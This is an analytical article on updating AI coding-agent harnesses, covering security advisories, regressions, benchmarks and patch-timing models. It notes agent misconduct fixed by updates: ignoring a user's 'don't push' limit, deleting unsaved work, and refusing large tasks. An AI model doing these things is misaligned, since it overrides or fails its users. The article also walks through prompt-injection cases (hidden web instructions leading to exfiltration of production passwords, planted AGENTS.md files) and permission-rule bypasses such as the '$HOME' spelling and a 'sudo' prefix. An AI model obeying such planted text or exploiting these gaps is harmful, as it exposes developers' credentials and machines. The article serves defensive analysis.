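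Users on a slower release channel can also get security fixes late. Claude Code has a guard that should stop the agent from deleting critical folders, such as the user's home folder. Anthropic repaired this guard in April and May 2026, then fixed another gap in early October in version 2.1.288. The "stable" channel on npm was still at 2.1.285 then, according to Windows Forum's *Claude Code 2.1.288 Fixes Dangerous rm Bypass, but npm Stable Lags* (2026). The gap affected people who had turned off permission prompts or allowed shell commands in advance, who probably needed the guard most.

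### Why disclosure changes the risk

Once a flaw is public, more people know how to attack a harness pinned to an affected version, even though the software itself hasn't changed. The advisory explains what was wrong, and if the harness is open source, anyone can compare the code before and after the fix. Attackers no longer have to discover the flaw themselves and only need to find someone who still runs an affected version.

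A vendor with automatic updates can reduce this risk for most customers by releasing a fix before explaining it. Anthropic's advisories show that it does this. Many contain a sentence like the one in GitLab's copy of CVE-2026-55607: "Users on standard Claude Code auto-update have received this fix automatically." They then advise people who update manually to install the latest version, but the flaw is already public by the time those people read the advice.

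The delay between fix and disclosure varies:

- Anthropic fixed the flaw in its editor extensions on 13 June 2025 and published the advisory ten days later.
- CVE-2026-55607 let a malicious project escape the Mac sandbox in versions 2.1.38 to 2.1.162. The fix came in 2.1.163, which claudekit's *Claude Code 2.1.163* dates to 4 June 2026, and the advisory followed on 25 June. The same summary lists a dozen bug fixes in that release, and the sandbox escape is not among them.
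- Pillar published the OpenCode flaw 21 days after the fix.
- Check Point waited 103 days after OpenAI's fix before it described the Codex flaw.

In each of these cases, someone who updated weekly would have had the fix before the details came out, but someone who updated quarterly could have missed all but the Codex fix.

In one case Anthropic also forced users off the old versions. In August 2025 it disclosed CVE-2025-55284, a flaw that could send the contents of a user's files over the network without confirmation. Anthropic had fixed the flaw in version 1.0.4 and, before disclosing it, had forced everyone on a version below 1.0.24 to update (GitLab, 2025). By the time of the disclosure, nobody could still be using an affected version, even by pinning it.

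### How quickly do attackers use a published flaw?

The general figures on how soon flaws are attacked come mostly from servers, network equipment and widely used business software. Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, found that the average time between a patch and the first known attack fell from 63 days in 2018–19 to five days in 2023. VulnCheck, which tracks attacks on known flaws, found that about 29% of the flaws newly exploited in 2025 were attacked on or before the day their CVE record appeared.

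These figures cover only flaws that somebody exploited, and attackers never use most published flaws. They show how fast an attack can come but are little help in judging how likely one is. For the 29%, even an immediate update after disclosure could have been too late. Unlike a server, a harness usually can't be reached directly over the internet, so an attacker has to get a developer to open a project, connect to a malicious tool or let the agent read hostile text.

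Turning a published fix into a working attack used to take skill and time, which gave slow updaters some protection, but AI models are taking that protection away. In April 2026, Anthropic described giving its model Claude Mythos Preview a list of 100 known memory flaws in the kernel, or core, of the Linux operating system. The model picked 40 that looked exploitable and, for each, tried to write a program that would give an ordinary user full control of the machine. More than half of the attempts succeeded.

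Many harness flaws should be easier to exploit than those. They tend to involve a misplaced settings file or an unusually written command, and a changelog entry can be enough for an attacker to work out the exploit. AI may therefore help attackers less by writing exploits than by reading every release of every harness and spotting which small changes are security fixes. If a vendor leaves a fix out of its release notes, the omission hides the fix from attackers less well than it used to, and customers on pinned versions still don't hear about it.

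### How many of these flaws have attackers used?

As of June 2026, no Claude Code flaws were known to have been exploited in attacks. *Anthropics claude-code Vulnerabilities* counts 34 CVE records for the program, none of which was in the catalogue of exploited flaws kept by CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency. Pik also knew of no attacks that used the fixes in the Backslash review. The accounts of the Codex, Cursor and OpenCode flaws above describe tests by researchers, with no known victims.

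Working attack code exists for some of these flaws. *Anthropics claude-code Vulnerabilities* counts three Claude Code flaws with public exploits, while vuln.today counts ten among the 25 it lists. The two trackers evidently define "exploit" differently, and vuln.today is not always reliable, since it lists some flaws as unpatched that Anthropic had fixed months earlier.

The absence of known attacks is only limited evidence of safety. CISA adds a flaw to its catalog of exploited vulnerabilities only when it has reliable evidence of an attack, and an attack through a harness can be hard to notice because the agent routinely runs commands and reads files under the developer's own account. Still, attackers have used malicious releases against users of AI tools several times, as in the attacks on Nx, Cline and LiteLLM. In publicly known cases so far, bad updates have harmed more harness users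 than missed updates have.

### Weaknesses that no update closes

A language model receives its instructions and the material it works on as one stream of text, so it may follow an instruction that someone has hidden in a web page or file. Security researchers call this prompt injection. Vendors can make it less likely or limit the damage, but no release so far has eliminated it.

*Your AI coding agent can read everything you can* (Heaton, 2026) describes a test of GitHub Copilot's command-line agent by the security company Adversa AI. The testers put the agent in a mode that carries out steps without asking, then had it read a web page containing hidden instructions. Within 28 seconds, it had sent a file of production passwords to the testers' server. One model did this in half of the attempts, and two others refused. When Copilot chooses the model automatically, the user doesn't see which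 one is running. GitHub declined to treat the report as a vulnerability, so users had no security fix to wait for. The choice of model mattered more here than the harness version.

A project can be dangerous even if its code looks clean. *Clean GitHub Repo Attack Exposes AI Coding Agent Risk* (eWeek, July 2026) reports a demonstration by 0DIN, Mozilla's AI security programme, in which such a project exposed a Claude Code user's computer to remote control by an attacker.

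Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable*, published on 22 October 2026, gives the clearest argument that vendors cannot fix some of these problems. Forever's software had stopped an agent on a customer's computer from installing a known malicious npm package. The agent was following a project instruction file, AGENTS.md, that somebody had planted in the Downloads folder. A web page can save a file there without a click, and a harness that starts in that folder reads the file as instructions from the user.

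Forever then tested the attack on Codex and Claude Code. In *A web page can drop AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md into ~/Downloads*, rulestack reports that Codex followed the planted instructions in more than 90% of attempts and Claude Code in about half. Forever concludes that there is "nothing here for OpenAI or Anthropic to patch", because an agent that obeys the instruction file in its folder is working as designed.

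The evidence for the danger is good but incomplete. The planted file was real, but Forever couldn't find out how it had reached the customer's machine (David, 2026, *AGENTS.md in Downloads*). Forever showed that a web page could have put it there, but nobody has seen an attacker do this. Forever also sells protection against such attacks. Its estimate that about half of its customers run an agent in the Downloads folder may not hold for other companies.

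Vendors can fix part of this problem, so the claim that they have nothing to patch goes too far. The planted file worked by getting the agent to rewrite its own configuration, and a harness can require permission for that. Microsoft treated a similar step in Copilot as a flaw and fixed it in 2025. A vendor could also make its harness ignore instruction files in the Downloads folder, or ask the user about new ones. Codex and Claude Code behaved differently in Forever's tests, which suggests that design and training already matter. But Forever is right about the underlying problem. An agent that reads instructions from files can encounter a hostile file in any folder that other people can write to.

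Updates can also leave a security hole partly open. Anthropic closed a gap in Claude Code's deny rules in June 2026, but in October the developer behind the rulestack blog tried eleven ways of reading a forbidden file, and four still worked. The blog lists those tests in *Claude Code below 2.1.251 let code in its Bash sandbox redirect an*, a November post about another sandbox escape. The sandbox covers shell commands but not the tools that edit files, and attackers can exploit that difference. Anthropic had fixed a flaw with the same cause in version 2.1.64.

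For weaknesses like these, an agent's access matters more than its version. David advises people never to start an agent in the Downloads folder or any other folder they don't control. An agent without access to production passwords can't send them to anyone, whatever its version.

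## Do updates make an agent behave better or worse?

Updates have made agents both better and worse, sometimes in the same release. In the first controlled study, 35 successive versions of one harness completed about the same share of tasks with the same model, but the later versions cost much more to run. Individual updates have had larger effects. Some made an agent worse for weeks, while others stopped it from deleting files or ignoring its user's instructions.

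### How behaviour changes while the model stays the same

Updates can change how long an agent reasons, what text it receives and which permissions it needs. Anthropic made several such changes to Claude Code within one week of November 2026:

- On 3 November, subagents running on a different model from the main conversation stopped inheriting its effort level and began using their own model's saved or default level.
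- On 4 November, Anthropic removed an earlier fix, so resuming a conversation started on version 2.1.286 or earlier can now lose the model's previous reasoning.
- On 6 November, Anthropic changed the message that Claude receives when safeguards stop a subagent. It now tells Claude to retry with a narrower prompt or inform the user, instead of doing the work itself.
- On 9 November, mods (a kind of add-on that Claude can write) became able to use tools without a permission prompt, even where the user's own rules require one.

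Tool descriptions and prompts also affect an agent's behavior. Cursor gave OpenAI's Codex model a tool for reading warnings from automatic code checkers, but the model tended not to call it until Cursor explained in the prompt when to use it. Cursor's prompt also once included an instruction not to waste tokens, which sometimes led the model to refuse to continue large tasks.

The same change can affect two models differently. In Cursor's tests, GPT-5-Codex performed 30% worse when the harness stopped passing back the model's earlier reasoning. OpenAI measured a 3% drop for GPT-5 on a different benchmark.

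### The Claude Code complaints of spring 2026

In March and April 2026, many users complained that Claude Code had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three product changes and rules out the model's servers and API as causes.

The first was deliberate. Opus 4.6 sometimes reasoned for so long that the program seemed frozen, so Anthropic lowered the default effort from high to medium. In its tests, medium effort had given slightly worse results and much shorter waits on most tasks. Anthropic announced the change inside the program and made the setting easier to find, but most users stayed on the new default. Anthropic reversed the decision after users complained.

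The second was a bug. After a session had been idle for more than an hour, Claude Code was supposed to clear the model's old reasoning once to make resuming cheaper, but it cleared the reasoning on every later turn. The model had less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices, and users saw it forget things, repeat itself and choose odd tools. Anthropic believes the bug also made some users reach their usage limits faster.

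This bug got past human and automated code review, several kinds of automated tests, and daily use by Anthropic's staff. It appeared only in sessions that had been left idle, and an unrelated change to how the program displays reasoning hid it in most command-line sessions. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause.

The third change was an instruction in the built-in prompt that limited text between tool calls to 25 words and most final replies to 100. Anthropic had tested it for several weeks without seeing a regression. After the complaints, it ran a broader set of tests while removing lines of the prompt one at a time, and one test showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

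| Change | Live in 2026 | Published measurement | Repaired in | Would an earlier version have avoided it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default effort | 4 March to 7 April | "Slightly lower intelligence", no figure | 2.1.94, for some users | Unclear, but setting the effort by hand would have |
| Reasoning cleared every turn | 26 March to 10 April | None | 2.1.101 | Probably |
| Limits on reply length | 16 to 20 April | 3% drop in one test | 2.1.116 | Probably |

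The last column is partly inference, because Anthropic doesn't say which release introduced each change or whether a remote switch played a part. Anthropic fixed two of the changes in numbered releases, which suggests that they were in the program itself. The source of the change in default effort is less clear. According to Anthropic's *Changelog* (2026), version 2.1.94 restored high effort for Team, Enterprise and several other groups of users, but the entry doesn't mention the individual Pro and Max plans. Their default may have changed on the server or in another release.

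Someone who pinned version 2.1.98 on 9 April would have kept the reasoning bug after Anthropic fixed it the next day. The release notes for 2.1.101 don't mention the fix, so this person would have found no reason there to update. Someone who stayed on an older version to avoid the limits on reply length would also have missed support for Opus 4.7's new "xhigh" effort level, which Anthropic introduced on the same day as the limits.

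InfoQ (2026) describes some outside evidence of the decline, an audit by Stella Laurenzo of 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls. Laurenzo found that Claude had shifted from researching a problem first towards editing straight away, and that its reasoning had become shallower. These symptoms closely fit Anthropic's account, though Anthropic hasn't confirmed every claim in the audit. An auditor can see from logs like these that behaviour changed, but can't easily tell whether the fault was in the harness or the model.

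### Codex: faults on the server and in the program

OpenAI investigated similar complaints about Codex in October 2025. In *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*, Tibo (2025) reports that the team found no single large cause. Two of the smaller causes were on OpenAI's servers, so pinning the harness version would not have prevented them. Some older hardware gave slightly worse results, and a bug in how the server chose tokens made the model switch languages mid-answer in fewer than 0.25% of sessions.

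The harness also contributed. Results got worse each time Codex summarised a long conversation within a session, and a growing share of sessions used summarisation.

Tibo's team then tested every version of the Codex command-line program from 0.40 onwards. The versions performed equally well, and from 0.45 the program used about 10% fewer tokens because of a better file-editing tool. A team that had pinned a version before 0.45 would have paid more for the same results.

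Those tests were not conclusive. johnzfitch, the user who found the cause, writes in *Ghost in the Codex Machine* that version 0.43.0 introduced a regression on 1 October through code meant to harden the program against attack. OpenAI's report of 31 October doesn't mention it. johnzfitch reported the regression on 8 January 2026, and OpenAI fixed it in version 0.80.0. Anyone who updated normally had the fault for more than three months.

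### Thirty-five releases with one model

Cases like these come to light because users complain, so they are weak evidence about a typical update. In *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026) more systematically tested 35 releases of Qwen Code, Alibaba's open-source harness, using the same model on their own server throughout. They ran each release twice on 50 SWE-bench Verified tasks, for a total of 3,500 runs.

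The average success rate was 30.5%, with no significant trend over time. One of the earliest releases had the highest score, 39%, and the lowest score was 23%. Token use did rise, from about 391,000 per task in the first nine releases to 668,000 in the latest releases. The prompt and tool descriptions had grown by about 8%, and the agent needed 18% more exchanges with the model. Because Qwen Code resends the whole conversation at each exchange, the two increases compound.

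Some of the jumps were sudden. Version 0.1.5 came out one day after 0.1.4 and used 52% more tokens, while its success rate stayed at 26%. Its developers had rewritten the search tools and changed how the harness presents tool output to the model. Version 0.3.0 more than doubled token use, but its success rate also rose, from 26% to 33%. All the changes behind these jumps had passed the project's automated checks, which test whether the program works, not how well the agent performs.

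A change of a few points in success rate from one release to the next means little, though Ben Sghaier and colleagues treat such changes as real differences between releases. Two runs of the same release disagreed on 12.3% of tasks. At that rate, chance alone gives the difference between two releases a standard deviation of about 3.5 points, and the best and worst of 35 equally good releases would typically be about 10 points apart. The actual gap was 16 points, so some releases probably were better than others.

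The study also covers only one harness and one model. Vendors tune new releases for new models, so later versions of Qwen Code may do better with later models than this test could show.

### Updates that stopped harmful behaviour

Many updates make an agent safer in ways that a benchmark score doesn't capture. Anthropic's changelog for April 2026 includes these fixes:

- In "auto" mode, which approves many actions without asking, Claude Code could ignore explicit limits from the user such as "don't push". Version 2.1.90 fixed this.
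- Automatic cleanup could remove a subagent's working folder even if it held files that Git was not yet tracking. Version 2.1.98 stopped this, which could have destroyed unsaved work.
- A company's permissions could stay active after an administrator had removed them, until the user restarted the program. Version 2.1.97 fixed this.
- A user who had allowed the file-search command "find" had also, without meaning to, allowed its option for deleting files. Version 2.1.113 ended the automatic approval.
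- A rule against a command failed if the agent put another command, such as "sudo", in front of it. Version 2.1.113 fixed this too.

Someone who had pinned version 2.1.89 to avoid the limits on reply length would have missed all five and would also have had the reasoning bug.

Version 2.1.163, released on 4 June 2026, fixed both old and recent faults. Anthropic's *v2.1.163* lists a fix for company permission rules, which could fail to apply for an entire session if the program started with a fresh settings folder and the rules arrived from the server during startup. It also lists a fix for rules that protect folders inside the user's home folder, which the agent could get around by writing the home folder's location as "$HOME".

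The same release fixed a regression from version 2.1.154, which had changed the location of temporary files for every command instead of only for commands in the sandbox. The change broke some software builds, including those that use Bazel. But 2.1.154 also stopped Claude Code from discarding a company's whole policy on MCP servers because of one bad entry, so for a week an affected team had to choose between working builds and a reliable policy.

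Release notes don't always give enough information to make such choices. Classmethod's *Claude Code v2.1.162 to v2.1.165 Major Updates* (2026) points out that the notes for 2.1.165, released one day after 2.1.163, mention only "bug fixes and reliability improvements".

### An old harness with a new model

A pinned harness can become less suitable because the models it runs change. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) explains that a harness contains assumptions about what the model can't do, and that these go out of date as models improve.

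In late 2024, for example, Cursor's agent harness limited how many tools the model could call in one turn and enlarged any request for too few lines of a file. *Continually improving our agent harness* (Heule and Katz) describes how Cursor later removed most of these guardrails as models got better at finding what they needed. A newer model in the old harness would still have had to work within them.

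A new model may also need something that the old harness lacks. OpenAI trains its models to edit files with patches, while Anthropic trains its own to edit by replacing text. According to Heule and Katz, a model given the unfamiliar editing tool uses more tokens and makes more mistakes. Cursor also had to adjust its prompts for a model that began refusing work as its context filled up. Cursor works on such changes for weeks before a new model comes out, and a pinned version contains none of them.

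Other problems are more obvious. Claude Code versions before 2.1.111 had no "xhigh" effort level for Opus 4.7, and versions before 2.1.113 could return an error when running that model through one kind of Amazon Bedrock setup. Vendors also withdraw features. Anthropic scheduled the removal of Opus 4.8's faster mode for 30 November 2026, after which requests for it will return an error whichever version the user has.

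It is uncertain how much a poor match between model and harness hurts performance. *Claude Sonnet 5 with Cursor* (Compagna, 2026) tested Sonnet 5 shortly after its release. The model produced working code for 83.2% of tasks in Claude Code but only 63.1% in Cursor, although Cursor usually did better in this comparison. Compagna traced nearly all of the gap to Cursor processing the model slowly, which made tasks time out. A harness can therefore lower a new model's success rate by 20 percentage points, but neither harness tested was an old version.

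Keeping an outdated prompt seems to do less harm. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) reports that the company removed more than 80% of Claude Code's built-in prompt for models such as Opus 5, with no measurable loss on its coding tests. Some of the old rules conflicted with users' requests, for example by discouraging code comments when a user wanted them. But Anthropic doesn't report that scores rose without those rules, so the old prompt may have few drawbacks beyond extra tokens and some irritation for users.

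Teams' own rules can go out of date too. *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (Hassanzadeh Aliabadi, 2026) recreated five past failures with and without the rules written to prevent them. With the newer Sonnet 5.5, the agent finished four of the five tasks, and the paper concludes that such rules can outlive the problems they were meant to solve. This evidence is only suggestive, because the test used one person's project and three runs per condition. None of these tests compares an old and a new release of the same harness on a newly released model, which is the comparison a team that has pinned its harness would most want to see.

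### How many runs does it take to test an update?

A team can make that comparison itself by running the old and new versions on a fixed set of tasks from its own work and checking each result automatically. Both versions should use the same full model ID, effort level and settings. Alternating between them also helps, because a problem on the vendor's server will then affect both.

Suppose the old version succeeds in 80% of runs, and the team wants to detect a fall to 75%. It accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of noticing a real drop of that size. The number of runs needed for each version is:

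n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × (0.80 × 0.20 + 0.75 × 0.25) ÷ 0.05² ≈ 860

The first two numbers come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and the 80%. The middle part measures how much single runs vary, and 0.05 is the drop.

This formula treats every run as a new, randomly chosen task. If both versions attempt the same tasks, differences in difficulty cancel out and the team needs fewer runs. It can then replace the middle part of the formula, 0.3475, with the share of tasks on which two runs of the same version disagree. With Qwen Code's figure of 0.123, the number needed falls to about 300 runs of each version, such as 50 tasks run six times. But the result applies only to those 50 tasks, and a team should measure its own rate of disagreement.

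| Drop from 80% | Runs of each version, new random tasks | Runs of each version, same tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 60 | 20 |
| 10 points | 230 | 75 |
| 5 points | 860 | 300 |
| 3 points | 2,300 | 850 |

A quick test can therefore catch a severe decline but not a small one. If a team runs 50 tasks once on each version, an update that is really 5 points worse will score at least as well as the old version about one time in six. Most teams could not afford to detect a drop of 3 points, about the size Anthropic found. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) estimates that a complex run with a leading model costs $5 to $15. At that price, the 600 runs needed to detect a 5-point drop would cost $3,000 to $9,000.

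The team should set its pass threshold before seeing any results. Bhardwaj recommends three possible verdicts: pass, fail and inconclusive. For example, an update could pass if the plausible range for the change in score rules out a drop of more than 5 points, and fail if the whole range is worse than a 5-point drop. Suppose the old version scores 80% and the new one 77%, with 300 runs of each on the same tasks. The 90% range runs from a drop of 6.3 points to a gain of 0.3, so the result is inconclusive. If the true drop is 3 points, the team would need roughly 830 runs of each version for the range to typically exclude a 5-point drop.

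Bhardwaj also describes ways to reduce the testing needed. The team can check the evidence after each run and stop once it is strong enough, which reduced the number of runs by 78% in Bhardwaj's experiments. It can also compare the agent's behavior, such as which tools it uses and how many steps it takes. This revealed 86% of the changes in a test where pass/fail results revealed none, but a change in behavior isn't necessarily a decline. Token use is also worth recording, since a jump of 52% can show up long before a small change in success does.

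Permission rules are much easier to test because most of them are ordinary code that gives the same result every time. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) recommends keeping a table of commands with the expected decision for each, and checking the rules against it after every change. One check per command is enough, except in modes where the decision depends partly on a model. Such a table would have revealed the "$HOME" gap only if it had included that spelling, so a team should add a test whenever a vendor or researcher reports a new way around a rule.

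## How long should one wait before installing an update?

Waiting a few days to install an ordinary harness update is probably worthwhile, because it avoids most malicious releases and delays fixes only briefly. Waiting for months adds little protection and leaves known flaws open for much longer. If attackers are already using a flaw, even three days can be too long to wait for the fix.

### The 2002 rule

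System administrators faced a version of this choice long before AI agents existed. A security patch can itself be faulty, so installing it on the first day is risky, but so is leaving the flaw open. Beattie, Arnold and colleagues (2002), in *Timing the Application of Security Patches for Optimal Uptime*, turned the choice into a rule. An administrator should install a patch at the first moment when:

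p_fail(t) × recovery cost + patching cost ≤ p_breach(t) × breach cost

Here t is the time since the vendor released the patch. The other terms are:

- p_fail(t), the chance that the patch will break something, given what people know about it by then.
- The recovery cost, which is the expense of undoing a bad patch, including delayed work and lost business.
- The patching cost, which is the effort of installing the patch, whether it is good or bad.
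- p_breach(t), the chance that leaving the flaw open leads to a break-in.
- The breach cost, which is the expense of cleaning up after a break-in and investigating it.

The left side is the expected cost of installing the patch now, and the right side is the expected cost of leaving it out.

The chance that a patch is bad falls with time because each day that other people run it without trouble is further evidence against a hidden fault. The chance of a break-in rises because news of the flaw spreads and somebody writes an attack tool that unskilled people can use. Attackers eventually lose interest in an old flaw, but the model covers only the period when the risk is growing.

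If installing costs almost nothing and a break-in costs C times as much as a bad patch, the rule shrinks to p_fail(t) ≤ C × p_breach(t). Suppose C is 4. On day 1 the patch has a 10% chance of being bad and the flaw a 1% chance of leading to a break-in. Since 10% is more than 4 × 1%, the administrator should wait. By day 10 the chances are 5% and 2%, and since 5% is less than 8%, it is time to install. (These numbers are invented.)

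### Where 10 and 30 days came from

Beattie and colleagues examined 136 CVE entries from 1999 to 2001 to find out how often patches are bad. Of the 112 entries that had a patch to judge, vendors had revised or withdrawn the patch in 20, or 18%. Adam Shostack, one of the researchers, later rounded this to about one patch in six in a mailing-list post, *Re: Microsoft and Security* (2004). Half of the 20 bad patches came to light within 17.5 days, but the slowest took 500 days. Three of the replacement patches were also faulty.

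The researchers then plotted how many of the problems vendors had resolved by each day after the first patch. The curve climbed steeply at first, then bent at about 10 days and again at about 30. Waiting beyond either point would have avoided few additional bad patches, so they suggested patching at about 10 or 30 days.

This advice uses only half of the rule, the risk of a bad patch. The researchers had no usable figures for the chance of a break-in, because many victims never report attacks and nobody knew how many machines were vulnerable, so they told administrators to estimate it for their own sites. A patch has become fairly safe to install by 10 or 30 days, but the two risks may not balance at those times. LWN's *When should one apply security patches?* (2002) pointed out that the answer would be different for a flaw under active attack. The two bends also depend on just 20 bad patches,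 and the researchers acknowledged that a larger sample might not show them.

A later case, a faulty Microsoft patch from August 2017, fits the 30-day figure. *To Patch, or not To Patch?* (2023) describes how administrators on public forums spotted the problem together, noticed Microsoft's replacement within hours or days of its release, and judged it safe to patch about four weeks after the original patch came out.

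### What has aged

Installing a harness update now takes almost no effort, since the program often updates itself, so the effort of patching hardly affects the rule. Releases are also much more frequent. In 2002 a vendor typically issued one patch and replaced it only if it was faulty. A harness vendor may release ten or more versions in a month, so a version that is 30 days old has been in use long enough to show whether it works, but it probably also has flaws that later versions have fixed.

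With such frequent releases, a fixed delay does little against regressions. If a vendor ships a regression on Monday and fixes it in a new version on Friday, someone who installs every version three days late gets the regression on Thursday and the fix the following Monday. They have the regression for four days, the same as someone who updates immediately. The delay helps only if the vendor withdraws or replaces the bad version within three days, or if the user hears about the problem in time to skip it. Waiting works much better against malicious releases, because registries usually withdraw them.

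Attackers have become faster too. *Certifying Ghosts* (2026) reports that, across 3,549 pairs of flaws and exploits, the median time from disclosure to the first exploit fell from 771 days in 2018 to zero in 2025 and 2026. The zero is partly due to rounding to whole days, and the data leave out flaws that nobody exploited. Even so, the risk of a break-in starts to rise much sooner after disclosure than it used to.

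The 2002 rule also does not account for updates made by an attacker. Beattie and colleagues treated these as a separate problem that administrators could handle by checking the vendor's signature. That was reasonable at the time, but several later attacks, including the one on SolarWinds, produced malicious releases with valid signatures.

### Replaying twelve years of attacks

In *Software Updates Strategies*, Di Tizio, Armellini and Massacci (2022) used records of real attacks to estimate the part of the rule that the 2002 researchers had to leave blank. They studied 86 "advanced persistent threats", which are skilled groups, often linked to states, that pursue chosen targets. Using more than 500 reports, they identified about 350 campaigns by these groups between 2008 and January 2020. The attackers exploited at least one software flaw in 162 campaigns, and in 119 of those they used only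 flaws that were already public.

The researchers then worked out how a company would have fared under different update policies. They assumed it used Microsoft Office, the Java runtime, and Adobe's Acrobat Reader, Flash Player and Air, all on Windows. For each month, they compared the versions the company would have been running with the versions each campaign could attack. They counted a campaign as successful if it could have broken in during any month.

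They compared four policies:

- An "immediate" company installs every new version as soon as it appears.
- A "planned" company also installs every version, but only after a delay for testing.
- A "reactive" company ignores new versions until a flaw in its current one becomes public, and then updates after the same delay.
- An "informed reactive" company does the same but pays for early news of flaws that are not yet public.

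| Policy | Delay | Updates installed | Chance of compromise if attacked | Odds compared with the best case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | None | 360 | 22–58% | 1–4.9 times |
| Planned | 1 month | 357 | 58–64% | 4.9–6.2 times |
| Reactive | 1 month | 44 | 61–67% | 5.5–7.0 times |
| Planned | 3 months | 350 | 72–75% | 9.1–10.5 times |
| Reactive | 3 months | 44 | 74–76% | 9.8–11.3 times |
| Planned | 7 months | 337 | 86–88% | 21.7–24.5 times |
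| Reactive | 7 months | 44 | 85–86% | 19.4–21.7 times |

In the best case for each policy, waiting one month to install an update raised the chance of compromise from 22% to 58%, which is 2.6 times as high. The odds of compromise (the chance of compromise divided by the chance of no compromise) were 4.9 times as high with a one-month wait and 9.1 times as high with a three-month wait.

Reactive companies did about as well as planned ones while installing 44 updates, 12% as many as immediate updating required. With a one-month delay, the two policies had the same outcome in at least 90% of campaigns. A company that always updates a month late misses most of the benefit of installing every update. New versions can also contain new flaws, which a company that rarely updates may avoid. Learning about flaws early made almost no difference.

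We can learn little from these results about a wait of a few days. Most reports give only the month of an attack, so the researchers calculated each chance twice, once assuming that the update came first within the month and once assuming that the attack did. For immediate updating, the chance ranges from 22% to 58%, and the upper end equals the best case for a one-month delay. The chance for a company that waits three days is somewhere in that range, but the data can't show where.

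The comparison with immediate updating matters more for a harness than it did for the companies in the study. *Are Software Updates Useless Against Advanced Persistent Threats?* (2023), a follow-up by members of the same team, called immediate updating unrealistic because companies usually test updates first. But it is close to the default for someone who installs Claude Code with Anthropic's installer.

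The percentages also apply only to a company that one of these groups has already chosen to attack through one of the five programs, and most developers never face such an attack. In more than half of the campaigns, the attackers exploited no software flaw and relied mainly on methods such as deceptive emails, which faster updates would not have stopped.

### Would the cost of delay be higher today?

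For flaws that attackers use, waiting a month to update is probably riskier now than data from 2008–2020 suggests, because AI may help attackers act sooner. Turning a patch into a working attack often took an expert days or weeks, according to *CyberBinGym* (2026). *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) expects AI to make this very quick, although it also warns that careless updates can cause downtime. In the older data, about 47% of the flaws that attackers first used after publication were in use within 30 days. The rest gave even a company that updated monthly some time to act, but fewer flaws would do so if more of the first attacks now come within days.

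Attackers may exploit flaws faster without exploiting more of them. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, studied 13 large US organisations to which Anthropic gave early access to Claude Mythos Preview for finding flaws in their own and open-source software. The number of flaws they disclosed more than doubled relative to Chinese technology firms without access. The number of their flaws that attackers exploited did not change relative to other large firms, so the share exploited fell. Mosk treats this fall as suggestive, and attackers did not have the same model at the time.

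Any replay of old attacks also fails to capture how real attackers adapt. *When Replay Misranks Vulnerability Patching Rules* (2025) uses a game-theoretic model with invented inputs to show that a replay can therefore misrank patching policies. For example, if most companies updated only after a flaw became public, skilled attackers would have more reason to study fixes that vendors had not announced.

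Newer work mostly addresses other questions. *VulnGym* (Della Penna, Parracino and colleagues, 2026) simulates a company under attack by two state-linked groups, but it compares ways to choose which flaws to patch first, not how long to wait before patching.

### Adding malicious releases to the rule

A malicious release adds one more cost to the left side of the 2002 rule:

p_fail(t) × recovery cost + p_mal(t) × compromise cost + patching cost ≤ p_breach(t) × breach cost

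The new term, p_mal(t), is the chance that a version still available after time t contains an attacker's code. It falls within hours or days, because most known malicious releases are taken down that quickly. The chance of an ordinary bug falls over weeks. A short wait therefore removes most of the risk of malicious code but only a little of the risk of ordinary bugs.

If an update fixes no security flaws, the right side is zero and there is no security reason to install it. But harness vendors often fix flaws without announcing them, so users can rarely be sure that an update fixes none.

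The rule as written applies to one update. To choose a standing policy, a user can add up both risks over a year. The following inputs are illustrative:

- Attackers publish one malicious release of the harness every two years, and it stays available for 12 hours.
- The user's machine checks for updates once a day, so it has a 50% chance of installing that release.
- A three-day wait avoids 90% of such releases.
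- The vendor ships ten security fixes a year.
- A compromise costs the same whether it comes from a malicious release or an unpatched flaw.

Without a wait, the user can expect 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 compromises a year from malicious releases, or one every four years. Waiting prevents 90% of them, or 0.225 a year. But it also delays each of the ten fixes by three days, so the user spends an extra 30 days a year exposed to a flaw that already has a fix. Since 0.225 / 30 = 0.0075, waiting reduces the expected number of compromises as long as the chance of a successful attack is below 0.75% per flaw per day.

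If the user instead freezes the harness so that every fix arrives 90 days late, the added exposure is 900 days and the threshold drops to 0.025%. (Someone who jumps to the newest version once a quarter is only 45 days late on average, so for that person the threshold is about 0.05%.)

### Is the real chance of attack above or below the threshold?

Waiting avoids 0.225 compromises in this example, or 0.0225 for each of the ten delayed fixes. So waiting is worthwhile if each unfixed flaw has, on average, less than a 2.25% chance of being used against this user during the delay, however long the delay is.

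Mosk's figures give a rough ceiling for that chance. Among flaws published between January 2024 and March 2026, attackers exploited 1.8% of those in the 13 organisations' software within 90 days of publication, and about 1% of those from most other vendors. Roughly half of the exploited flaws were already under attack when they became public. A flaw counts as exploited if there was evidence of an attack on anyone, so the chance for one developer is much lower, but the figures leave out attacks that nobody detected.

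By this measure, the three-day wait is easily the best option, and the 90-day freeze also does better than immediate updating. Because the three-day wait already avoids 90% of malicious releases, the freeze can prevent at most another 0.025 compromises a year, and it adds 870 days of exposure. The freeze is better than the three-day wait only if the chance of attack is below about 0.003% per flaw per day.

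A developer few attackers would target might be below even that. But the example uses only ten security fixes a year, while Pik found more than thirty in Claude Code in just over two months. With 100 fixes a year, the threshold for choosing the freeze over the three-day wait drops to about 0.0003%. At that level, the freeze makes sense only for someone whose agent almost never handles outside material.

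### Which input reverses the answer?

The table varies one input at a time. Each figure is the highest daily chance of attack per flaw at which waiting is still better than updating immediately.

| Change to the example | Three-day wait | 90-day freeze |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.75% | 0.025% |
| The machine checks for updates every hour | 1.5% | 0.05% |
| The wait avoids 50% of malicious releases, not 90% | 0.42% | 0.014% |
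| One malicious release every ten years | 0.15% | 0.005% |
| Each malicious release is available for 2 hours | 0.13% | 0.004% |
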